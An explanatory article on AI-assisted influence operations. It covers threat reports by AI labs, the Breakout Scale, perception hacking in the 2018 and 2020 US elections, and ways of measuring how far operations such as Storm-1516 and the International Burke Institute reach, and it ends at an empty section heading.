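# When public warnings about AI manipulation help the manipulator

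## What is an influence operation, and who warns the public about it?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Governments, technology companies and researchers warn the public about these operations and about weaknesses in AI systems that a manipulator could exploit. The warnings help people recognise a deception and help platforms remove it. They can also help the manipulator, most simply by making a weak operation seem powerful.

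One example is a Russian operation that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named "Stop News". It ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the United Kingdom. In October 2024, OpenAI placed it in Category Three of a six-category scale of reach, largely because British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional: the operation had used technical flaws in the outside sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. A year after the first rating, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lowered it to Category Two. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025. OpenAI had therefore publicly credited the operation for a year with partners it had probably made up. The activity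 looked like the work of a marketing company, which could show such a rating to its clients, although nobody has shown that this one did.

Definitions of an influence operation differ in emphasis. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), an early statement from a platform's security staff, emphasises organisation. It describes governments or other organised groups acting to distort political sentiment, usually for a strategic or geopolitical end. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) emphasises that the people involved hide their identity or intentions. Under both definitions, the material can be true. Weedon and colleagues included the use of fake personas to spread genuine stolen documents during the 2016 US presidential election. False stories are not always part of an operation, since many people spread falsehoods under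 their own names or only to earn money from clicks.

The people or firm running an influence operation are its operator, and the government or client that pays them is its sponsor. Sometimes a state propaganda office fills both roles, but often they are separate. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, traced about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency whose political line changed depending on who was paying. They could not establish who the customers were. A defender is anyone whose work is to find, expose or remove influence operations, including fact-checkers, platforms, AI laboratories, researchers and government agencies.

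### What AI does in this work

Much of what operators ask AI to do is office work. The people behind Stop News would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a short video script, then a French translation of the script, and then a search-friendly description and hashtags. Other operators use AI to generate profile photographs, write biographies for invented reporters, or forge government documents. Some use it to manage their staff. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who had Claude write employment contracts, job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal process, and then asked it which employees to keep. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on covert campaigns.

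AI has not supplied influence operations with an audience. A Russia-linked user in the same OpenAI report produced seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful post drew more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful drew 57 on an account with 827. The investigators concluded that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text. The posts make a natural comparison, but they are only one batch.

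Influence operations that use AI also still rely on people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that a Russian operation recruited people in Latin America to do original research for a fake research centre. The recruits apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including making fake leaked documents.

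*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of well-documented operations by the analysis firm Graphika, concluded in November 2025 that AI had increased the speed and scale of production but not the quality. The material had bad grammar, stiff synthetic newsreaders and, on some sites, prompts that the operators had pasted into the articles by mistake. The review also judged earlier expectations of sophisticated AI-driven campaigns largely overstated. In October 2026, OpenAI rated one operation at Category Four and another at Category Five. The company had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* attributes the two operations to Russian and Iranian operators who used fake journalists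 and a fake think tank, techniques that long predate chatbots.

### Who publishes warnings, and what they gain

A threat report is a public account of misuse, published by the defender that found or stopped it. AI laboratories began publishing these reports only recently. OpenAI started in February 2024 and by October 2025 had reported more than 40 networks, a count that includes hackers and scammers. A laboratory may see an operation while the people running it are still planning and writing. A social media platform usually sees it later, once the posts are circulating, but can see better who reads them.

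Platforms have published their findings for longer, and some have shared their data with outsiders. In August 2019 Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government, and a team of three at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research group, analyzed them. One of the three describes the work in a collection of essays for investigators that Jackson, Smith and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Government agencies such as VIGINUM publish technical reports, and prosecutors sometimes disclose influence operations in court filings. Commercial threat-intelligence firms such as Graphika and Recorded Future sell their monitoring to clients and publish part of it.

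All of these publishers give public-spirited reasons for their warnings, and the reasons have merit. For example, Anthropic's published findings allowed OpenAI's investigators to link an operation they had stopped in 2024 to a later one. But each publisher also benefits from publishing.

An AI laboratory that reports misuse shows regulators and customers that it is watching. It also has an opposite interest in reporting that the misuse achieved little, because that reassures people about the product. OpenAI's October 2025 report does both, and opens with the company's case to the US government for what it calls democratic AI. A laboratory can even be a party to the dispute. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a campaign from China that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. A platform that removes fake accounts protects what it offers, conversation with real people. For an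 agency, a named culprit can be grounds for sanctions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a wrong attribution could lead governments to retaliate on mistaken grounds. Research groups depend on grants, and an essay in the same collection advises investigators that unexpected and more complex questions can help attract funding. For a commercial firm, a striking public report is presumably also an advertisement.

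Publishers' incentives are a reason to look at how a report supports its claims, but they don't show that all publishers exaggerate. Graphika, which sells protection against influence operations, published the argument that the AI threat had been oversold, and OpenAI publicly lowered its own rating of Stop News.

### How to read a threat report

OpenAI's reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly describe each case under four headings. "Actor" covers who seems to be responsible, "behavior" how they worked, "completions" what they got the model to produce, and "impact" how far the material spread. This layout closely resembles the "ABC" model (actor, behavior, content) that Graphika also uses. Anthropic also describes its response and lists indicators, such as web domains and account names, that other defenders can search for in their own systems.

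Some parts of such a report rest on better evidence than others. An AI lab knows what a user typed because it holds the records. It often has to infer who the user is from language, working hours and the use of particular websites, so the word "likely" appears often. Impact is even harder to establish. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly observe an operation once it goes live, so its investigators turn to public sources and data from other companies. Some of the most impressive figures come from the operators, and those who sell influence have an obvious reason to inflate them. For example, a Turkish technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

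### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Ben Nimmo, proposed a firmer basis for comparing operations, with six categories based on how far an operation's material has spread. Nimmo later became one of OpenAI's investigators, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use the scale. An investigator asks how many communities the material has reached and how many platforms it is on. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a news source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social media.

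Suppose a foreign government pays a marketing firm to stop a country from building a container port. The firm sets up forty fake accounts on X that claim the port will poison the fishing grounds. The posts reach only one community of people who already oppose the port. This operation is Category One because it stays within one community on one platform, and it would still be Category One if that community had thousands of members.

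The firm then copies the posts to Facebook, TikTok and a blog, where only the same circle reads them. This puts the operation in Category Two. It would also be in Category Two if it had stayed on X but reached anglers and environmentalists as well as the original circle.

In Category Three, the operation has broken out on several platforms, which means that real people outside its own accounts have picked up its material. Anglers, parents' groups and a nationalist forum are sharing the claim.

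A national newspaper now runs an article about public anger over the port and quotes two of the fake accounts as ordinary citizens. The operation has spread beyond social media and entered Category Four, because the paper has carried the claim uncritically to new readers, whether or not it agrees with it. In a similar case in 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* illustrated a story about Starbucks with two tweets from Russian troll accounts.

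The operation reaches Category Five if a famous singer or the leader of the opposition repeats the claim. Nimmo ranks this above press coverage because a politician can set off reports in many outlets at once, and a singer reaches people who never read the news. It reaches Category Six when something happens outside the conversation, such as the minister suspending the building permit. The 2020 paper also includes calls for violence in this category, and Nimmo's later essay for Jackson and colleagues adds operations that pose a credible risk of a direct effect.

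The scale measures an operation's potential influence. People have to see material before it can persuade them, but seeing it may not persuade them. A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. In February 2026 OpenAI put a Russian network whose main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers at the top of Category Three, because no mainstream outlet had carried its material. It put a campaign in Argentina whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers at the low end of Category Four, because regional news sites had published some of its articles. A long campaign can spend years in Category Two and jump to Category Five for a week, so Nimmo recommends rating separate moments. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but fits poorly where fake personas slowly build relationships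 inside a community.

Publicity can raise an operation's category on the scale, which is a problem for anyone about to publish a warning. A careless news story can turn a Category Three operation into a Category Four. Nimmo therefore asks investigators to state the category whenever they share a finding, to reduce the risk that they raise it themselves.

### Three audiences

A warning reaches the public, the operation's sponsor and other defenders, whatever its author intended. Outsiders tend to forget the sponsor. Operators have superiors and clients who want results. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and the instructions for the Argentine campaign required daily progress reports.

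An operator can benefit from perception hacking, which means exploiting the public's fear of manipulation to create a false belief that it is widespread or effective. The operator can also show a sponsor a warning from a well-known company as outside proof that the work is worth paying for. Operators can benefit from distracting defenders too, since fact-checkers who spend time on a trivial operation have less time for serious ones. Because operators can read the reports, even an accurate warning may be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

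## How does an operator gain by looking bigger than it is?

Facebook's 2021 report on influence operations between 2017 and 2020 defines perception hacking as creating a false impression of widespread election manipulation, even when there is no evidence of any. A 2021 election-security page from the University of Southern California (USC) restates the idea more strictly, saying that operators use fake accounts and content to convince people that influence campaigns exist when they don't.

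Facebook's definition covers an operator that runs a hundred real accounts and claims to run thousands. It is the more useful of the two definitions because the two best-documented cases, around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, both involved real activity.

### What the term leaves out

Most disinformation tries to make people believe something about the subject of a debate, as the fake accounts did in the container port example, but perception hacking tries to change how people see the debate itself. The marketing firm would be doing this if it announced that it secretly ran half the accounts arguing about the port. That would be odd for a firm hired to stop the port, because it would discredit the real anglers who oppose the port. Perception hacking suits an operator that wants people to distrust a process more than it wants a particular result.

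Operators also exaggerate to their sponsors to win or keep a contract. The lie may be the same one they would tell the public, but the public may never hear it. A public claim can also serve this purpose if the operator sends the resulting news stories to the sponsor.

Defenders sometimes make an honest mistake and overestimate an operation, as OpenAI did when it first rated Stop News. It is perception hacking only if the operator meant to create the false impression. Outsiders rarely have direct evidence of that intent, so they usually have to infer it before using the label.

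### How the claim spreads

The operator starts with a fear people already have, preferably one with some basis. By 2018 many Americans knew that Russian trolls had posed as Americans in 2016, so a claim that they were doing it again sounded plausible.

An operator can claim to have changed voters' minds with only a web page or a video, which is much easier than building an audience and persuading it. The operator then needs people with a larger audience, usually journalists or officials, to repeat the claim. They have good reasons to do so, since a real attack on an election would be important news. Some of their readers will conclude that someone has rigged the vote, and others will become less sure that it is honest, which is also useful to an operator that wants distrust.

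The claim doesn't have to be true, because readers can't easily check it. Covert manipulation is meant to be invisible, so someone who looks for signs of it and finds none can conclude either that nothing happened or that the manipulators hid it well.

A denial may spread the claim further, because officials have to describe the claim to deny it, and some people will first hear of it from them. Officials can also speak only for what they know, so careful officials say that they have no information about a successful attack, which is weaker than saying that there was none. The denial also comes from the institutions that the operator wants people to distrust. These are reasons to expect some harm from a denial, but measuring that harm takes experiments on trust.

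### The 2018 midterms

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian troll farm, a company that paid people to post under false identities. A US special counsel had indicted it over interference in the 2016 presidential election. A few days before the midterm elections of November 6, 2018, a single-page website appeared whose creators claimed to be the IRA. They approached several American reporters who covered disinformation. According to The Washington Times (2018), the news site ThinkProgress received a private message from a Twitter account that linked to the page.

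The page told Americans that their intelligence agencies were "powerless". It claimed "thousands of accounts" on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, and said that hundreds of Americans were working for the trolls without knowing it.

At first the reporters had little to write about. One of them, who worked for CNN, had seen only a random, anonymous website making wild claims that weekend. The reporter later described the episode in *A last minute election surprise, claiming to be from Russia* (2018), a CNN story that the local television station KBZK republished.

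Facebook then made the website newsworthy by accident. On November 4, the FBI had tipped the company off about accounts it believed had foreign links. Facebook blocked them and announced this on the evening of November 5, without naming the accounts. On election night, the website published a list of Instagram accounts it said it had created. Facebook had already blocked most of them and then blocked the rest.

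Only the FBI, Facebook and the people running the accounts should have known the names, so the list was good evidence that the people behind the website had some connection to the network, or at least to someone who knew it well. It did not show that the network had influenced anyone, or that there were thousands more accounts, but it made the rest of the page harder to dismiss. The CNN reporter asked whether a successful Russian campaign had been going on "under everyone's noses", and whether the whole thing was bluster to cover up a lack of impact. Both questions were reasonable, but the people behind the website had succeeded in getting a national news organisation to ask the first one.

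The network was real, and some of its accounts were popular. *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) gives Facebook's final count of 141, made up of 36 Facebook accounts, six Pages and 99 Instagram accounts. About 1.25 million people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, including just over 600,000 in the United States. The Pages were almost entirely in French, and only about 60 of their 65,000 followers were American. They had spent about $4,500 on advertising, none of it on ads that ran in the United States.

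The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council that investigates online manipulation, studied traces of the accounts in web caches and other people's reposts. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) found divisive posts on race, guns and abortion, often on both sides of the same issue. Other accounts posted mostly harmless material about celebrities. A fan account for the comedian John Oliver had more than 95,000 followers, while those for the actress Jennifer Lawrence and the rapper Kid Rock had far fewer. DFRLab concluded that many of the accounts were still building an audience. CNN could see only some of the archived posts and found nothing in them explicitly about the midterms.

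Even the connection to the IRA remained uncertain. Some accounts had shared images with the watermarks of known IRA accounts, and some made grammatical mistakes typical of Russian speakers, but DFRLab did not treat these similarities as proof. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said the network might have been connected to the IRA but that Facebook was not best placed to say for certain. He also pointed out that trolls have an incentive to overstate their influence, and thought they had done so here. Facebook's count doesn't strictly disprove the claim of thousands of accounts, because the website had also mentioned Twitter and Reddit, but the website never produced the others.

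US agencies had anticipated something like this. By the time the list appeared, they had released a joint statement warning that foreign actors might try to sow discord by "lying about their own interference activities" (reproduced in Fogel, 2018, *Document*, on the legal-affairs site Lawfare). CNN quoted the statement in its story, so readers at least got the claim and a reason to doubt it together.

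### The Iranian emails and video of October 2020

By the autumn of 2020, American voter data had caused false alarms. In September, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Michigan's voter data was on a Russian hacking forum. *Analysis of Wednesday's foreign election interference announcement*, by Cable and Thiel, explains that researchers found the file matched Michigan's public records. Anyone could have requested the same data from the state. A Florida file that caused similar claims had the same format as that state's public data.

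On September 28, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems, issued a notice about such stories, *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Cast Doubt* (2020). The agencies said that people can buy much US voter information or find it in public sources. They acknowledged that hackers had obtained some registration data in recent years, but said that this had not affected voting or the results.

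Iranian operators were already preparing a claim of this kind and had stolen some real data to support it. The fullest account is a US indictment from November 2021, whose charges remain allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Two Iranian Nationals For Cyber-Enabled Disinformation*, the two accused men worked as contractors for an Iranian company that had provided services to the Iranian government. They and others tried to get into about eleven state voter websites in September and October 2020. The group downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from a misconfigured system in one state, which the department did not name.

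The theft required little sophistication. CISA and FBI's October 30 advisory, *Iranian Advanced Persistent Threat Actor Identified Obtaining Voter Registration Data*, describes a script that requested voter records from a website one at a time, raising the identification number by one with each request. The operators sent several hundred thousand requests, and some returned a record.

The group then prepared a different message for each side of American politics. Posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, it emailed tens of thousands of registered Democrats and threatened them with injury unless they changed their party affiliation and voted for Donald Trump. It warned Republican members of Congress, people connected to the Trump campaign and journalists that Democrats planned to use security flaws in registration websites to edit postal ballots and register voters who did not exist.

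A video accompanied the messages to Republicans, and some of the emails to voters linked to it. It seemed to show a Proud Boys hacker breaking into voter databases and using the stolen data to fill in ballots meant for soldiers and other Americans overseas.

Cable and Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concluded that the operators had very likely staged the break-in. The hacker in the video used sqlmap, a common tool that sends database commands through a website's input fields to make the site reveal its data. The operators had failed to black out an internet address, which showed that the target was a server in Moldova. The server had no obvious purpose, and its owner had set it up to report database errors in detail, which makes this kind of attack much easier. The results appeared almost immediately, which is rare in real attacks of this type. A random machine in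 Moldova was also unlikely to hold a table of voters for every US state.

The claim about ballots was weaker still. At the end of the video, the hacker scrolled through folders named after 40 states but opened only ballots from Alaska. Charles Stewart, a professor at MIT, told the researchers that rigging an election with this kind of ballot would be like breaking into a bank "with a butter knife". Voters have to print, sign and post these ballots, which are rare enough that officials would notice a flood of them. Election offices across the country received only 23,291 in 2016, fewer than 600 of them in Alaska.

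John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly blamed Iran on the evening of October 21, a day after the emails went out. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it probably the fastest such disclosure the United States had ever made. Defense One's *Iran Using Voter Data to Spoof Floridians, Warn US Intelligence Leaders* (2020) quoted his estimate that the process had previously taken months or years. The operators' carelessness helped officials act quickly. An official in The New Arab's *US caught Iranian hackers behind fake Proud Boys emails through 'dumb mistake'* described how analysts had combined clues from the video with other intelligence, including intercepted communications.

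But the answer also risked alarming people. Ratcliffe began by saying that Iran and Russia had each obtained some voter registration information, and only later said that the video's claims were untrue (ODNI, *DNI John Ratcliffe's Remarks at Press Conference on Election Security*, 2020). He did not say how many voters were affected, or that much of this kind of information is public anyway. ABC News headlined its story *Russia, Iran have obtained voter data in election interference campaign* (Mallin and Barr, 2020). The headline was accurate, but anyone who read only the headline would have learned the most alarming part of the announcement without the reassurance. The fact-checker Sherman (2020) added some of the missing context by pointing out that public records contain this information.

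The announcement also became a partisan dispute. Ratcliffe had said that Iran sent the emails partly to damage Trump. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee rejected this and told Americans to listen to the heads of the FBI and CISA instead, in a reply reproduced in International Business Times' *Iran Implicated In 25,000 Threatening Emails Sent To Democratic Voters*. Voters who wanted to know whether to worry now had to decide which official to believe.

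Staying silent would probably have been worse. Tens of thousands of people had already received a threatening email, which in some cases included their home address, and they needed to know the Proud Boys had not sent it. Cable and Thiel thought the operators had succeeded in drawing attention to themselves, but that the rapid response had limited the spread of their false claims.

### Was the Iranian operation a bluff?

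The operators had stolen voter data from one state, but their video implied access to about 40. The break-in it showed was simulated, and the ballot scheme could not have worked. On these points, the operation is a clear example of perception hacking, because it relied on people believing that the operators had a power over the election that they did not have.

The threatening emails worked differently, because a stranger who knew someone's name and address could frighten them even if they had complete confidence in the voting system. Prosecutors charged both men with voter intimidation, which would have been a crime even without the video.

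It therefore makes more sense to apply the term to particular claims than to whole operations. Calling the entire campaign a bluff would have misled the voters whose data was stolen, while announcing only the theft would have helped the operators. In a joint report in March 2021, the U.S. Departments of Justice and Homeland Security called Iran's claims "false or inflated". They separately reported that Russian and Iranian campaigns had compromised several networks that managed some election functions, without materially affecting voter data, voting or the count.

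The 2018 case also mixed a real operation of 141 accounts and Pages, which had a large combined following, with an unsupported boast about thousands more. It is harder to find a case with no operation behind the claim at all. The story about Michigan's voter data comes close, since nobody needed to hack anything to get the file. But nobody has shown that whoever posted it wanted to frighten voters, and a criminal might have posted it to impress other criminals.

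### Warning people about false claims

US agencies kept issuing notices after 2020. CISA (2022) announced a joint notice with the FBI before that year's midterms, covering false reports of cyberattacks among other tactics. FBI and CISA's *Just So You Know* (2024), issued on September 12, said that presenting voter data as proof of a hack was one of the most common tactics. It also explained that having voter data does not show that anyone broke into a registration database, a rule readers could apply themselves.

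This is a sensible way to warn people. It makes the operator's evidence less impressive before anyone has seen it, without advertising any particular operation. It also remains useful when a theft turns out to be real. CISA later found that the Iranian operators had collected records during a period that began the day after the 2020 notice appeared. The notice's central point was that stolen registration data had not changed votes in the past, and that was still a useful answer to the video.

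The notices have weaknesses too. They tell people to rely on state and local election officials, whom someone worried about a rigged election may already distrust. Their assurances are also necessarily cautious. In both 2020 and 2024, the agencies said they had "no information suggesting" that a cyberattack had stopped anyone from voting. The notices contain no evidence about whether their readers became harder to fool.

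Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave a similar warning in August 2022. *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reported that the company had not yet seen any coordinated fake accounts aimed at that November's midterms. David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, was more concerned about operations that would seek attention by getting other people to talk about how effective they were. He wanted the public to understand that such operations are "sometimes not that effective".

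An example in the same Meta quarterly report supports his point. A Russian troll farm that called itself CyberFront Z paid people to post in favour of the war in Ukraine, but comments that supported Ukraine or opposed the war typically outnumbered theirs. Details like this give readers a sense of proportion. Without them, even a warning about perception hacking mostly reminds people that manipulators may be at work.

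### Claims of AI power

Few documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve an operator frightening the public with an AI capability it didn't have. The closest is the Turkish election-manipulation platform with its unverified view counts, but those figures were part of a product for sale, so they are better described as boasting to a client.

One likely reason for the shortage is that most operators who use AI want to hide it. A public boast about AI would have ruined the disguise of the fake journalists and fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Operators may also see little need to boast when other people overstate the threat for them, presumably often in good faith.

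An operator that only wanted to spread distrust would have more to gain from claiming to control a million AI personas, and the claim would be hard to disprove. The 2018 website could list real accounts, and Facebook could count them. An operator claiming a million personas could decline to name any, saying that this would expose them. An AI laboratory could search its own records for signs of the operation, but it could not rule out that the operator was running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

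## How far do AI-assisted operations really reach?

Judging whether a boast or a warning exaggerates an operation requires knowing what the operation achieved. "Reach" can refer to several different measures, and publishers tend to quote whatever figure they have. Output is the amount of material an operation produces, and exposure is the number of people who see it. Share of conversation is the proportion of public discussion about a subject that repeats the operation's story. An operation may also change what people believe or how they vote, which is the effect most people fear.

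Suppose the firm fighting the container port writes 2,000 posts over a summer, and 20,000 people see at least one. In the week after its biggest push, people write 5,000 posts about the port, and 400 of them (8%) mention poisoned fishing grounds. Perhaps 50 people who supported the port now oppose it. A newspaper could accurately report any of these numbers, but the number of people who saw covert propaganda would make a more striking headline than the number who changed their minds.

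### Output

AI has had its clearest effect on output. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a study of DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed propaganda network. A team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI. Output doubled, and the articles remained persuasive. This fits Graphika's view that AI had increased the volume of propaganda rather than its quality. But a count of articles doesn't show how many people read them.

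Counts of false stories have the same weakness, because each claim adds one to the total however many people saw it. By December 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, had debunked 400 Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. In *400 and Counting*, Maitland and Lee (2025) reported that covert operations had overtaken Russia's official media that year as the biggest source of such claims. They singled out an operation that Microsoft had named Storm-1516 as increasingly "prolific and harmful". Their count is good evidence that the operation was prolific, but weaker evidence that it was harmful.

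### Exposure

Exposure is harder for outsiders to measure, because only a platform has records of what each user saw. Some of the best figures come from a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) studied 49 networks that had hidden who ran them and had posted about politics to Americans. Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, was a co-author. Meta, which had removed the networks, supplied data on how many American adults saw their posts between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

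At least 37 million Facebook users saw something from these networks, about 15% of the site's active American adults. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or 2%. But Meta had classed only 13 of the 49 networks as attempts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, and those 13 reached 15.3 million Facebook users, about 6%. The other 36 used politics to attract clicks and make money. Counting all 37 million users as the reach of influence operations would therefore more than double the measured figure.

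Most of those 15.3 million people saw very little. The political networks' posts had about 56 million views on Facebook, an average of fewer than four per person over nearly eight months. Just 1% of Facebook's active users accounted for 55% of all views of the 49 networks' posts. For some users, the data covered all the political content that appeared on their screens. Among those who saw any of the networks' material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of their political content, and only 3% for a user at the 99th percentile.

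Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, largely because users outside the networks reshared their posts. One group in Kosovo had only a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts, which posted memes and links to copies of Fox News stories. Unconnected users reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times. Users reshared posts from Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, millions of times. People who saw such material tended to be older and more conservative than other users, and already saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

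The totals are minimums, since they omit any network that Meta never caught. They count actual views, whereas the well-known estimate that the Internet Research Agency reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election measures potential exposure over two years. The main difficulty in applying the results now is that they predate ChatGPT. An operator today could write the networks' 82,000 Facebook posts far more cheaply. That would give it more chances to produce something popular, but strangers would still have to share it.

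### A share of the conversation

An operation can also affect a debate by changing its subject. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026), a paper by Clemson University researchers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, measured how well Storm-1516 did this with invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife. Two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, explained the work to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

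Storm-1516 spreads stories through what researchers call narrative laundering. The operators make up a story, post it online, and then use social media influencers to pass it to communities likely to believe it. If this works, real people repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

The researchers followed 11 such stories over about a year and a half, including ones about a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti sports car and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The stories were useful to study because they contained unusual words. Hardly anybody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, and the jewellery story is hard to tell without the word.

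The researchers could therefore work mostly with counts instead of collecting millions of posts. For a story about a yacht, they counted the posts on X that contained "Zelenskyy", or a variant spelling, and how many of those also contained "yacht". They divided the second count by the first to get the story's share of the conversation. If 100,000 posts mentioned Zelenskyy in a week and 7,500 of those also mentioned a yacht, the share would be 7.5%. The researchers compared the weeks before and after each story appeared, and read a large sample of full posts to check that the counts weren't misleading.

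Before the stories appeared, their keywords were practically absent from posts about Zelenskyy. In the first week afterwards, they appeared in an average of 7.5% of those posts, which Linvill rounded to 8% in the interview. The share fell to 1% in the second week. Posts linking Zelenskyy to corruption in general rose from 10% of the conversation to about 17%. Real events are very unlikely to have coincided with all 11 stories, though a real scandal might explain a jump in one of those weeks.

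Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate such a result, and it is large for a single invented story, but it was brief. If the stories didn't overlap and disappeared after two weeks, they made up a little over 1% of the conversation about Zelenskyy across the whole period. The increase in talk of corruption was about as large as that share, so it may have consisted almost entirely of people discussing the stories.

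The study does not show that anybody believed the stories. Posts that mocked or fact-checked the Cartier story would contain the same keywords as posts that endorsed it, and so would posts from the influencers the operators used. In a quiet week, a few hundred posts can also make up a large share of the total. And the researchers chose well-documented stories, which probably left out some that got little attention.

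Linvill argues that Storm-1516 isn't necessarily trying to change anyone's beliefs. A politician who sees constant talk of Zelenskyy's corruption may conclude that voters care about it and act accordingly, even if few voters do. This is plausible, but the keyword counts don't test it, because they measure what people posted rather than what politicians concluded. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

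### OpenAI's ratings

The Breakout Scale is related to exposure, but it doesn't count viewers. But investigators can apply it to almost any operation, even when no platform has released data. When OpenAI reported on five operations in 2024, none rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The table lists some of OpenAI's ratings since then.

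| OpenAI report | Operation | Category | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Helgoland Bite", aimed at Germany | Two (upper end) | 1,755 Telegram subscribers and over 27,000 followers on X, but little authentic engagement |
| October 2025 | "Stop News" | Two | Reduced from Three because its media partnerships were probably fictional |
| February 2026 | Russian network with a large Telegram channel | Three (upper end) | About 1.4 million subscribers, but no mainstream coverage |
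| February 2026 | Campaign in Argentina | Four (lower end) | Some articles on regional news sites |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Three (lower end) | Few views for most posts, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", comments | Two | Little engagement |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", articles | Four | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
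| October 2026 | "Dark Clark" | Five | A public response from a politician |

Johnson reported that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations by October 2026 and concluded that those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is probably true, but if OpenAI measured reach by the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because an operation reaches Category Four by getting news coverage.

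### A think tank with few readers

The International Burke Institute was an elaborate operation that did not find an audience. Its website gave an address in Israel and listed experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned users, very likely in Russia, who were using ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute.

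OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 were copies. One had come from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. The operators had not used OpenAI's models for these articles, though some of the text seemed to be machine-translated. For example, an article on Germany called the country's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

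Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that others had died before the institute existed. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that at least three of the council's current or former experts were on the list and none had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

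The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Brandt thought the operation's reach was modest but its infrastructure notable, and OpenAI likewise emphasised that the operators could expand it later. Possible expansion is a good reason to expose an operation early, but readers can easily miss that it is a prediction. A long account of stolen papers and borrowed professors makes the operators seem formidable, although it mostly describes what they produced.

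### What "Dark Clark" told its superiors

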